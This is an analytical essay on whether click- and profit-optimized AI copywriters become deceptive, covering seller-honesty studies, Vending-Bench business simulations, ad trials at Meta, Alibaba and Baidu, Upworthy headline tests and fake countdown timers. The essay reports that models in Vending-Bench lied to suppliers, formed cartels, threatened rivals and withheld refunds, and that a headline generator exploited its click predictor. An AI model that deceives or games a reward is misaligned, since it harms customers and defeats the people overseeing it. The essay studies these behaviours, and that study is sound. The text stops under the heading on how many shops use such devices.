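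The kind of seller a model is told to be also matters. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gave models 20 seller personalities, ranging from "sell at all costs" to one that valued long-term customer relationships. The more honest sellers got lower sales scores. But another language model gave those scores, and it saw only the seller's words, not the facts about the product, so it couldn't penalize a false claim it didn't recognize.

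Counting false statements can also miss ways a seller misleads customers. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a customer choosing a laptop asks about a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises a "vibrant, responsive panel" instead of answering. The agent never makes a clearly false claim, so two measures of deception score it zero. A third measure, which compares the customer's beliefs with the laptop's real features, scores it 0.6 out of 1. An ad that offered vague praise instead of disclosing missing features would likewise pass a check for unsupported claims.

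### Running a business for profit

The experiments so far involve single pages or short conversations. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores them only on the money in their account at the end. In a competitive version, usually four models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

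*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 13 models. The models were told to run the business profitably, with no instructions for or against deception. A language model classified the emails, and ordinary software compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. False claims were the most common.

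Low stock raised the odds of such an email by 58%, and receiving one from another business raised the odds of sending one back by 65%. The effect of low stock is similar to what happened in the courtroom game, where prosecutors invented more when the juror was harder to convince.

The emails went to rival businesses, not customers, and people often tolerate bluffing between competitors that they would not accept in an ad. Li and colleagues also didn't run a comparison without a profit goal, so the 12.6% can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

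Andon Labs' July 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 include conduct that would harm customers directly. The model made a record average of $11,182, but it "also lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds", according to Andon Labs, quoted in Novak's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (2026). It invented competing bids to use on suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Models could report problems to management but received only an automatic reply that the report might or might not be acted on. A model that treats the test as a game with no rules against lying could behave better in a real shop.

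Earlier and later models behaved differently on the same task. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and found no deceptive behaviour. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

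Opus 4.8 also made less money, but the comparison doesn't show how much profit, if any, came from lying. Novak reports that, according to Andon Labs, Anthropic had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", and the business training had contributed to both the dishonesty and the profits. But a model without that training might also earn less because it is worse at business or easier to cheat.

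If this explanation is right, the effects of instructions are also harder to separate from those of training. A seller who only prompts a model to "maximize profit" may be using one that its developer already rewarded for success at business tasks, and the prompt could bring out habits from that earlier training. In an experiment that compares a model before and after training on clicks, those habits would be part of the baseline.

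### How much depends on the model

The cleanest comparison of models told to pursue profit tests safety judgments, not ads. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on company documents that paired an ambiguous warning sign, such as a rising number of workplace incidents, with an internal expert's reassurance. Across 3,600 trials, an instruction to maximize profitability made the models dismiss the risk 6.8 percentage points more often. The increase was more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.

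Those three models are good evidence that a profit goal doesn't have to distort a model's judgment. Opus 4.8's year without detected deception also supports this. So does the low rate of flagged pitches from El and Zou's untrained models, whose prompt asked them to stay true to the product description. A careful developer, or a seller who writes a careful prompt, can probably avoid much of the deception that results from simply telling a model to sell.

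It is hard to conclude from these results that a particular company's models are safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unaffected in So's experiment, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' test. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the profit instruction, while Claude Opus 5 lied to suppliers. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but they make it risky to infer one model's behavior from another's.

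In some tasks, honesty varies little between models. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five untuned models bargain over groceries, every model, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4 for honesty when playing the side that knew both price limits. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called $1.95 a "fair price" when it could have accepted $1.29. Models may differ less here because bluffing is an accepted part of bargaining.

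Models differ enough that an ad platform could change how many false claims it produces just by switching to a new version, with the same prompt and no new click data. In a before-and-after study of a live ad system, researchers would have to keep the underlying model fixed, or they could mistake the effect of an upgrade for that of optimization.

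## Ad generators trained on real clicks

In early 2024, Meta ran a trial with almost 35,000 Facebook advertisers to compare two ad-writing models, only one of which had been trained on click data. Jiang and colleagues, who published the results in July 2025, compared how many clicks each model's ads received but not how honest the ads were. This trial, the largest of a click-trained ad writer, therefore doesn't show whether such training makes ads more deceptive.

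### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama, the click-trained model, and its competitor both began as a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Meta first trained them to imitate rewritten ads. Contractors wrote some of these examples, and a larger language model wrote others, following instructions such as "make actionable" and "focus selling point". Jiang and colleagues note that machine-written examples tend to contain more made-up details, so the models may have learned to make up details before any training on clicks.

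The competitor's training stopped there, but Meta trained AdLlama further using a reward model. Meta had trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in their text. Each ad had at least 2,000 impressions.

When shown new pairs, the reward model picked the ad with the higher CTR only about 57% of the time. Some of its apparent mistakes must be due to luck in the click counts, since 2,000 impressions are too few to rank ads with similar CTRs reliably. But if a feature such as a deadline slightly raises CTR across thousands of pairs, the reward model can still learn to favour it, even if it can't reliably pick the higher-CTR ad in any one pair.

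Jiang and colleagues then used RL to maximize the average value of this formula:

reward(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the model's rewrite, and the reward is the reward model's score for that rewrite. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the imitation model. Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the rewrite. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. The numbers β and α set the weight of each penalty.

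The formula has no term that directly measures whether the rewrite is faithful to the original, and its length penalty gives the model a small incentive to drop qualifications.

With too much training, the reward model's score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data to choose a version from before this happened. These checks may not catch a false claim that gets real clicks.

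### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. Advertisers given AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

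Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, averaging 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. The extra versions also make the CTR result harder to interpret, because they gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from for each ad. Some of the extra clicks may have come from that choice instead of better writing.

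Several features of the trial limited how much training could encourage AdLlama to make false claims. It had only one round of training, on past ads written by people, so it never learned which of its own made-up claims earned clicks. Advertisers also had to select each text before it ran. This should stop some false claims, but most participants in the shoe-shop experiment were satisfied with pages that contained invented reviews and stock warnings. The reward was based on clicks instead of sales, so a false claim that persuaded people to buy but not to click would not have been rewarded.

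Jiang and colleagues reported clicks, impressions, and the numbers of ads and versions created. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports complaints, refunds, purchases, the accuracy of the ads or their use of urgent language. As considerations for future training, they mention creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy.

Meta could probably still fill this gap without showing anyone another ad, by having both models rewrite the same texts and counting how many rewrites contain unsupported claims. With 20,000 rewrites from each model, a rise from 2% to 2.5% would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

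### Learning from live tests at Alibaba

Alibaba went further and trained a model on the results of machine-written ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that writes product titles for ads on a large shopping platform. The system wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the style of successful ads. The platform then tested these million titles against the existing human-written ones for two weeks on 5% of its traffic.

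The training data consisted of 500,000 pairs of titles in which the machine-written title got a higher click-through rate (CTR) than the human-written one. Pairs with larger CTR gains got more weight. A pair got half as much weight if the machine-written title didn't also win in a parallel test, since its first win might have been luck.

In a test on a million other products, the trained model's titles had a CTR 4.76% higher than human-written titles. The same base model, prompted but not trained on clicks, wrote titles with a CTR 9.83% lower than the human-written ones. Without click training, the system would have lost money, which helps explain why companies do it. The system has run on all the platform's traffic since late 2024, and its titles have had a 1.11% higher CTR than human-written ones and earned 1.02% more revenue per thousand impressions.

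Chen and colleagues at Alibaba instructed the model in its prompt not to fabricate details such as prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but they don't report how often it complied. The courtroom experiments give some reason to doubt that it always did, because the benefit of a stricter prompt faded once training rewarded persuasion. If one of the million titles included an invented promotion and won on clicks, it could become an example of what to write.

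The published titles show a clear change in style. The human-written title for a heated knee massager lists its uses and intended customers. The trained model wrote "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!" and added that the product came with bonus herbal pads. The paper doesn't print the product information, which may well have mentioned the pads. But "Finally Found" makes the title sound as if a satisfied customer wrote it.

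One of the ads the system used as a style example begins "Say Goodbye to Back Pain". The advice accompanying it is to open with the customer's problem, then tell them what to do about it. Copying this structure for another product could easily produce a health promise that the product's description doesn't support, even if the model copies no facts from the original ad.

### Testing dozens of versions at once

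A company can also use click data without retraining the language model that writes its ads. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta used for promotional emails and push notifications. A small model trained on past A/B tests ranks a language model's drafts, and the language model uses the ranking to write improved ones. People then review the candidates, and a live test gradually sends more traffic to those that perform best.

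The main experiment tested 50 versions of an email, 10 written by people and 40 by the system, on 5.1 million recipients. The best machine-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, the best machine-written versions beat the best human ones by 46.7% and 36.2%.

Only 22 of the 50 machine-written email versions beat the average human-written one, and the version the ranking model ranked highest finished 43rd. The system succeeded largely by trying many versions and finding the few that did very well.

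Trying more versions also makes it more likely that one of them is misleading. If 2% of drafts are misleading, as in the earlier example, the chance that a batch includes at least one is about 10% for a batch of five and about 55% for a batch of 40. Human reviewers may remove such drafts, but Lee and colleagues' prompts do little to prevent them. The researchers told the language model to maximize engagement and "push the creative further", without mentioning accuracy.

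Open rates are a particularly poor guide to honesty, because people decide whether to open an email before they can see whether its content matches the subject line. Lee and colleagues didn't report purchases, which happen later and are a noisier measure.

*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) describes a similar method for image ads that hasn't yet used feedback from real customers. The system generates ads, collects ratings, and has a language model identify what the best ones have in common, then uses those findings to revise the prompts for the next round. The ratings came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulating people who had answered a long survey, and the eight products were fictitious. After ten rounds, the average rating had risen by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

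Because the experiment used no real products, it can't show whether the ads became less accurate. But images can mislead. One of Kang and Yoganarasimhan's illustrative revisions is to make a plant-based burger "look extra juicy with clear grill marks", which would be misleading if the actual burger didn't look like that.

### What click training did to the wording

Developers have known since at least 2021 that attractive ads can be bad for the people who see them. That year, in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Microsoft researchers trained a model with RL to write search ads and treated harm to users' experience as a risk of rewarding the model for attractive ads.

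The closest thing to an audit of this risk concerns headlines in a content feed, not ads. The Chinese search company Baidu built a system that writes several headlines for an article or video and chooses one for each user. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the headline-writing model on a reward that combined predicted clicks with faithfulness to the content, novelty and variety. They then repeated the training without the faithfulness reward and used another model to score how well the headlines agreed with the content.

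| Version of the headline writer | Predicted click score | Consistency with the content |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| After RL with the faithfulness reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| After RL without the faithfulness reward | 12.79 | 47.32 |

Without the faithfulness reward, consistency fell by more than a third from its level before RL. Including the reward prevented the fall and kept about three-fifths of the gain in predicted clicks. This result, based on click data from a real platform, is strong evidence that training an ad generator to earn predicted clicks can make it much less accurate.

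This result is weaker evidence that real readers prefer inaccurate headlines. Chen and colleagues at Baidu describe it as the headline generator exploiting biases in the click predictor, and they didn't test the unfaithful headlines on users. The novelty reward may also have reduced consistency, because it favored headlines that differed from the original. Training a version on clicks alone would separate the effect of the click reward from that of the novelty reward.

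Baidu tested the version with the faithfulness reward on users. CTR rose by 2.57% and time spent by 0.87%, which suggests that the new headlines weren't mostly disappointing people who clicked. The system chooses a headline for each person based on their age, education, estimated spending level and other information. Chen and colleagues at Baidu give the example of a group that prefers curiosity-provoking headlines to informative ones. The same kind of selection could direct misleading ads to the people most likely to fall for them.

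Baidu also has a search ad system that comes closer to continuous learning. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes ad descriptions and has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. The system's click predictor updates daily on new data, but the paper doesn't report how often the ad-writing model is retrained. *RELATE* comes closer to training on purchases, because its reward includes the conversion rate.

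The search-ad writer's reward also depends on whether the description matches the seller's landing page, which opens when someone clicks the ad. In tests, 87% of its descriptions passed this check, compared with 73% for Baidu's previous model and 63% for a model trained with Alibaba's method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Baidu gave instructions and examples but did not train on clicks, passed 56% of the time. Many of the unsupported claims in this task were therefore probably ordinary generation errors rather than a result of click training.

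The unsupported claims also didn't seem to attract many clicks. The system writes a draft, gets comments on it and revises it. Between the next-to-last draft and the final one, the share of ads that matched the landing page rose from 80% to 87%, while the predicted click-through rate fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%. That is encouraging, but these drafts came from a model that had already learned to be accurate. A model trained only on clicks might have found false claims that attracted many more of them.

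Wei and colleagues at Baidu illustrate the process with an ad for electric pianos. The first draft advertised free shipping and a limited-time discount, neither of which appears in the landing-page text printed in the paper. The checker flagged the free shipping and the writer removed it, but the limited-time discount stayed in the final ad. If the seller wasn't offering such a discount, the paper's example contains false urgency.

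### What the live trials left unmeasured

Reports on the live trials at Meta, Alibaba and Baidu leave out most of the information needed to tell whether optimization made the ads or headlines more deceptive.

| Outcome | What the companies reported |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the text | Nothing from Meta or Alibaba. Baidu reported automated scores from offline tests and, for search ads, human ratings of overall quality |
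| Urgent language | Nothing |
| Purchases | Nothing, although Alibaba and Baidu reported their own ad revenue |
| Returns and refunds | Nothing |
| Complaints | No figures, although Baidu has a button for reporting search ads |
| Harm to particular groups of users | Nothing |
| Later use of the platform | No significant change in Baidu's search-ad trial |

Ad revenue is a poor substitute for the missing outcome data, because a platform that charges for clicks earns the same amount whether the customer likes the product or returns it.

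Baidu's result on later use is weak evidence that the new ads didn't drive users away. The company found no significant change in daily users, searches per person or the long-term value of a user, but it assigned the new ads at random to page views, not to people, so the same person could see new descriptions on one search and old ones on the next. If misleading ads had driven that person away, both groups would have lost them. Meta's AdLlama trial would have had the same problem, because it assigned advertisers at random and any Facebook user could see ads from both groups. To measure lost trust, a platform would need to show some people only ads from the click-trained model and others only ads from the original, and follow both groups for months.

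## What headline testing selected for

Clickbait is the best-documented case of people choosing content by how many clicks it gets from real readers. Meta, Alibaba and Baidu published little about the ads and headlines that won their tests, but there are public records of the headline tests at Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters". People wrote Upworthy's headlines, so a language model's tendency to invent details can't explain anything in them.

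*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of the founders' first successes. The original caption of a video gave only the speaker's name, Zach Wahls, and his subject, family. They changed it to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. The new caption contains no false claim, but the reader has to click to find out what the couple got.

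### How Upworthy ran its tests

Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the most promising ones went into a test. Software showed each visitor one randomly chosen version, usually with an image, and a dashboard counted the clicks. The editors decided when to stop the test, and could then publish a version across the site or write new ones and test again. They sometimes chose a version that had not won. Ad platforms are now automating much the same process, without the editors' decisions.

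*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) covers 32,487 tests of 150,817 versions from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. The archive includes the text of each headline and the opening of the article, but no sales or advertising data and nothing about individual readers.

About a fifth of the tests are unreliable. In a 2024 *Author Correction*, Matias and colleagues reported that a fault in the website's cache had probably sent everyone the same version for a while instead of assigning versions at random. They advise researchers to exclude the 7,004 tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014.

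### Negative headlines won slightly more often

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) compared headlines for the same story in 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Words associated with sadness also raised CTR. Words associated with fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and words associated with anger had no clear effect.

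The average CTR was 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. Other features of a headline could matter far more. In one test of headlines about a child choosing between cartoon figures, two headlines each contained one negative word, but the one ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a CTR of 1.10% and the one with the phrase "Incredibly Troubling" had a CTR of 0.66%.

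An editor could hardly have noticed an effect this small. The average headline in the sample got about 50 clicks. With so few clicks, a headline with a 2.3% advantage would beat an otherwise equal one only about 55% of the time. That may be why positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines Upworthy tested.

Robertson and colleagues published before the correction, and their data include the months of faulty randomization, when competing headlines may have reached different readers at different times. There is no obvious reason this would favour negative words, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is less certain.

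### Vague headlines won up to a point

Publishers call the missing information in a headline a "curiosity gap". Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine results from earlier studies of whether it attracts readers. Such headlines put readers off in three of the results and attracted them in two, and the other four were inconclusive.

To find out why, they scored how concrete each headline was by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" is rated 5, the maximum, and "idea" is rated 1.62. They analysed 8,977 comparisons in which the image stayed the same. When all the headlines for a story were very vague, a more concrete one did better, with a predicted click-through rate of 0.91% against 0.86%. When all of them were very concrete, a vaguer one did better, with a predicted rate of 1.17% against 1.06%.

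Readers therefore seem to want some information but not all of it. Less detail would have increased clicks in 50.9% of the comparisons, whereas more detail would have done so in only 8.7%. So Upworthy, already famous for vague headlines, could often have gained clicks by making them even vaguer. Its visitors may have liked this style more than most people do, since many had arrived by clicking on a similar headline.

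The concreteness score measures how easily a reader can picture what a headline describes, which is not quite the same as how much it withholds. A pair of headlines in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) shows withholding more directly. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a CTR of 0.27%. A version that said only that "this superhero" has a mental illness had a CTR of 1.20%. Jung and An chose the pair because language models picked the wrong winner, so it isn't typical.

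### The archive says little about false headlines

Negative or vague headlines can still be accurate. Finding out whether false headlines win would require checking the headlines against the full articles, which the archive doesn't include, and in many cases fact-checking the articles too. Some headlines can't be checked at all. One tested headline about a map included the words "Felt Sick To My Stomach", and only the writer knows whether that was true.

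Upworthy may also have tested few false headlines, since it had fact-checkers on its editorial staff by 2015, according to Fortune (2015). If nobody wrote a false version, clicks couldn't have selected it. Upworthy's results therefore show that when writers mostly stick to the facts, headlines that withhold information get more clicks, and gloomy ones get slightly more. The results can't show which drafts would get the most clicks if the writer regularly made things up, as language models do.

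### What Facebook did about clickbait

Much of Upworthy's audience came from Facebook, where stories that got more clicks appeared higher in people's feeds. Facebook changed this in August 2014. El-Arini and Tang (2014) define click-baiting in *News Feed FYI* as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got a lot of clicks, but when Facebook asked people what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article.

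Facebook added two measures of what happened after the click:

- **Quick returns.** If people clicked on a link and came straight back to Facebook, the story had probably disappointed them.
- **Clicks compared with reactions.** If many people clicked but few of them liked, shared or commented on the story, it probably wasn't worth much to them.

Both measures partly account for readers' disappointment, as counting only the purchases customers keep would for ads, but neither is precise. Digiday pointed out that the first could penalize publishers who deliver the news efficiently, because a reader who learns a match result in five seconds also comes straight back.

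In August 2016 Facebook began to judge the headlines themselves. Its staff sorted tens of thousands by whether they withheld information needed to understand the story or exaggerated in a way that created "misleading expectations", according to eWeek. Facebook then built software, which it compared to an email spam filter, to find phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere (MediaPost, *Facebook Downgrades Clickbait News Titles in News Feed*, 2016). Pages and websites that relied on such headlines would appear in fewer feeds. Facebook later began treating withholding and exaggeration as separate signals and judging each post individually, Nieman Lab reported.

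Facebook needed further changes, which suggests the first one didn't solve the problem. A phrase filter can act before anyone clicks, but it will miss a false headline written in ordinary language. Tracking how quickly readers return to Facebook could catch that headline, but only if they realize within seconds that it was false.

### What happened to Upworthy

Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million in late 2013 to 68 million in December, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million in November 2014, according to an NPR story carried by KPBS (2017). Most of the fall came before Facebook began its campaign against clickbait in August 2014.

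An earlier change to Facebook's feed, in December 2013, is a better candidate for the cause of Upworthy's decline, though people disputed its effect at the time. Business Insider found that similar sites, including Elite Daily and Distractify, had also peaked in November and then declined. HuffPost replied that Distractify had grown from November to December, and that most of Upworthy's traffic had always come from a few big hits. In spring 2014, Upworthy's leaders blamed themselves for the continuing decline (Benton's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014)).

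Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* raised another possibility, that readers were getting tired of the style. The archive gives this some support. Robertson and colleagues found that the odds of a click were about 27% lower for each standard deviation later in publication date. The tests ran on Upworthy's own pages, where Facebook's ranking couldn't directly affect which headline a visitor chose. But the page layout changed over those years, and Facebook's changes may have altered who visited, so fatigue is plausibly only part of the explanation.

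Upworthy moved away from clicks as its measure of success. In February 2014 it introduced "attention minutes", which measure the time people actively spend on a page (Contently, 2014). In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". The company merged with Good Worldwide in 2017.

### Models that learn from the winners

Upworthy's editors had only memory and judgment to carry lessons from one test to the next, but a language model can learn from the whole archive. Jung and An showed a model with 8 billion parameters pairs of headlines whose click rates clearly differed. When they simply asked it which headline it would click on, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on the results of earlier tests, it picked the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 later pairs. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus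 5.5 picked the winner 72.1% of the time without such training.

The untrained model also preferred headlines that ask a question, which real readers click on less. Training on real clicks removed that error.

Jung and An's model only predicts which headlines will win. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere trained models to write winning headlines, in a project first released as *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025). They used the Upworthy tests and collected the text of each article so that the model could write a headline for it. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate reward model. Its β setting works like the one in the KL penalty.

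The share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, according to *From What Works to Why It Works*, a newer version of the paper. The odds rose by a factor of about 110, not far from the 148 in the earlier made-up example of misleading ads. Clickbait phrases in general became 10 to 25 times as common (Sudhir, 2026, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*). The model also overused a few words and almost stopped using rarer ones.

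This is good evidence that training on real test winners can turn readers' modest preference into an extreme habit. The figures measure word use rather than false statements, but if a website calls nearly half of its stories "shocking", many of those headlines must be exaggerating. The extra clicks also might not last. Readers in the original tests saw the word only occasionally, so their reaction is a poor guide to how they would react to seeing it in every second headline.

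### Learning why a headline wins

The researchers' alternative is to give the model reasons as well as results. It works in three steps:

1. A reasoning model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and suggests why the winners won. It might suggest, for example, that readers like a story with a clear protagonist.
2. The researchers test each suggestion by whether it improves the headlines generated across the whole training set.
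3. A search picks the best combination, and the model sees those hypotheses while it trains on the test results.

The penalty set by β limits how far the model moves, and the hypotheses influence which direction it moves in. A model that can link a headline's win to the protagonist is less likely to link it to the word "shocking".

Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from standard training. Clickbait and exaggeration fell, although the method didn't target either, and the vocabulary stayed richer. The researchers also tried penalizing clickbait directly, but neither that nor any other alternative improved every measure. According to Sudhir, the method still did well with only a quarter of the tests.

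The preference result is encouraging but modest, and it doesn't show that the new headlines would get more clicks. People told Facebook in a survey that they preferred informative headlines, but they clicked on the other kind.

Asking for reasons doesn't guarantee good ones. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes another system that generates hypotheses about popular headlines. One hypothesis was that words such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking" help a headline win by triggering curiosity. This may well explain the clicks, but a model that followed it would write clickbait. The Yale method relies on its second step to weed out such advice, so the definition of a better headline matters a great deal.

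Reducing clickbait would not necessarily reduce falsehoods. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as the overuse of legitimate techniques, such as appeals to curiosity and emotion. Its detector was trained on real headlines that a model had exaggerated while preserving their factual content. A detector trained this way learns to recognize hype, but it has no examples that teach it to recognize false claims, such as an ad describing a watch case as silicone when it isn't.

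### Free clicks and paid purchases

A publisher usually earns money when someone visits, even if the visitor leaves disappointed, but an advertiser often pays for the visit. If each click costs 50 cents, a clear ad that gets 30 clicks and 3 sales costs $5 per sale, while a teasing ad that gets 45 clicks and 2 sales costs more than $11. An advertiser who looks at sales therefore has good reason to drop the teasing ad. Systems trained only on clicks, as AdLlama was, have no sales data to correct them, so Upworthy is a fairly good guide to what they will favour.

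The archive is a much weaker guide to ads optimized for sales. Someone about to spend $40 has more reason to be careful than someone about to spend ten seconds, so vague wording probably loses much of its advantage. Optimizing for sales may instead reward specific false claims, and the archive contains almost no evidence about those.

A false claim about a product also takes longer to discover than a misleading headline. Upworthy's readers knew within seconds whether a story delivered what its headline promised, so Facebook could learn from how quickly they came back. An ad platform could use the same measure against teasing ads, but it wouldn't help with a false claim that the seller's own page repeats, because the customer would stay, read the page and buy.

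Outcomes after the click may also be harder to learn from. When Jung and An trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to predict from captions which of two short videos a person would watch for longer, it was right only about 56% of the time. The captions came from a Chinese video app, so the result may not carry over to ads and purchases. But if satisfaction with a product is similarly hard to predict from an ad's text, a system trained on both clicks and satisfaction would learn much more about what gets clicks than about what satisfies buyers.

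## False scarcity and countdown timers in online shops

Online shops often tell customers that a deal is about to end or that a product has almost sold out. Customers see these messages just before they buy, so a shop can measure their effect on sales, which the Upworthy tests couldn't do. The messages are also easier to check than most product claims, because anyone can wait for a deadline to pass and see whether the price changes.

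### Catching a false message from outside

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) was the first large survey of such messages. The researchers' software visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, opened up to five product pages on each, put products in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. The researchers then searched the text it saved for dark patterns. To test messages that changed over time, the software went back every four hours for five days.

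| Device | What the shopper sees | Number found | Confirmed false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | A clock running down to the end of a deal | 393 | 157 |
| Limited-time message | A sale that ends "soon", with no date | 88 | No test |
| Low-stock message | "Only 3 left" | 632 | 17 |
| High-demand message | A warning that a product is selling out quickly | 47 | No test |
| Activity notice | "35 people added this item to cart" | 313 | 29 |

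A countdown timer is false if the deal outlasts it. Mathur and colleagues made a video from the screenshots of each timer and looked for clocks that restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed. Two-fifths of the timers did one or the other. On the fashion site JustFab, for example, a deal was still available after its 60-minute clock reached zero.

Stock counts were harder to check because a falling number might reflect real sales, so the researchers looked at where the number came from. On 16 of the 17 sites with false counts, the page lowered the number on a fixed schedule. On the other, the page picked a random number each time it loaded. Some activity notices also used a random number generator to show how many people were "currently viewing" a product. The second-hand clothing site thredUP announced purchases by made-up customers, always from the same list of products.

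The figures of 17 and 29 are minimums, so the table doesn't show that shops lie about deadlines more often than about stock. Mathur and colleagues skipped shops whose stock count never changed, although a permanent "only 3 left" can also be false. They also left out activity notices that came from the shop's own server, since the code on the page doesn't reveal how the server got its numbers. By contrast, anyone can catch a false timer by waiting long enough.

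Some messages mislead shoppers without giving a false number. When the online shop 6pm ran out of a product, it told visitors "You just missed it", even if the product had been out of stock for days. Shoppers can't disprove a claim that a sale ends "soon" by waiting, because it gives no deadline. Of the 47 messages claiming high demand, 38 appeared regardless of the product, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that demand was low.

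### What a company's own records add

A regulator can also ask for a shop's sales and stock records, which outsiders never see. Such records mattered in the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s case against Emma Sleep, an online mattress company, in Britain. On 4 February 2022, Emma's website displayed "High Demand!" for a mattress, along with a claim of 6,458 views in 24 hours. Emma sold seven that day and had normal stock, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

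The number of views may well have been accurate, but the message misled shoppers by implying that the mattress might sell out. Checking the number against the site's visitor statistics would therefore not have caught the problem. Emma admitted to 55 such messages, and some versions of its site displayed one after as few as two visits.

Emma also advertised "limited-time" discounts with countdown timers every day for more than nine months in 2022, and again for 15 months from December 2022. One of the CMA's concerns was that timers restarted when a visitor refreshed the page, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm. In May 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that Emma had admitted breaking consumer law and signed binding promises to stop.

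Wowcher, a British discount site, had a homepage timer that counted down to midnight. The overwhelming majority of its products stayed at a similar price after the timer ended, according to ICPEN, a network of consumer protection agencies. Refreshing the page would not have revealed this, because the countdown stayed consistent all day. Wowcher later agreed to remove the permanent timer, DLA Piper reports.

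Shops can also end a deal briefly and bring it back, which a five-day check could miss. Emma's settlement covers this by banning a countdown timer if the same or a similar promotion runs within 28 days of the timer's expiry, or 21 days for Black Friday sales.

Shoppers who meet a false deadline can lose money by doing so. The Australian retailer Vuly restarted its countdown timer twice while its offer rose from "up to 30%" off to "up to 45%", according to Rijo (2026), in *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400 over sales*. Some customers who hurried may therefore have paid more than those who waited.

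### How many shops use them

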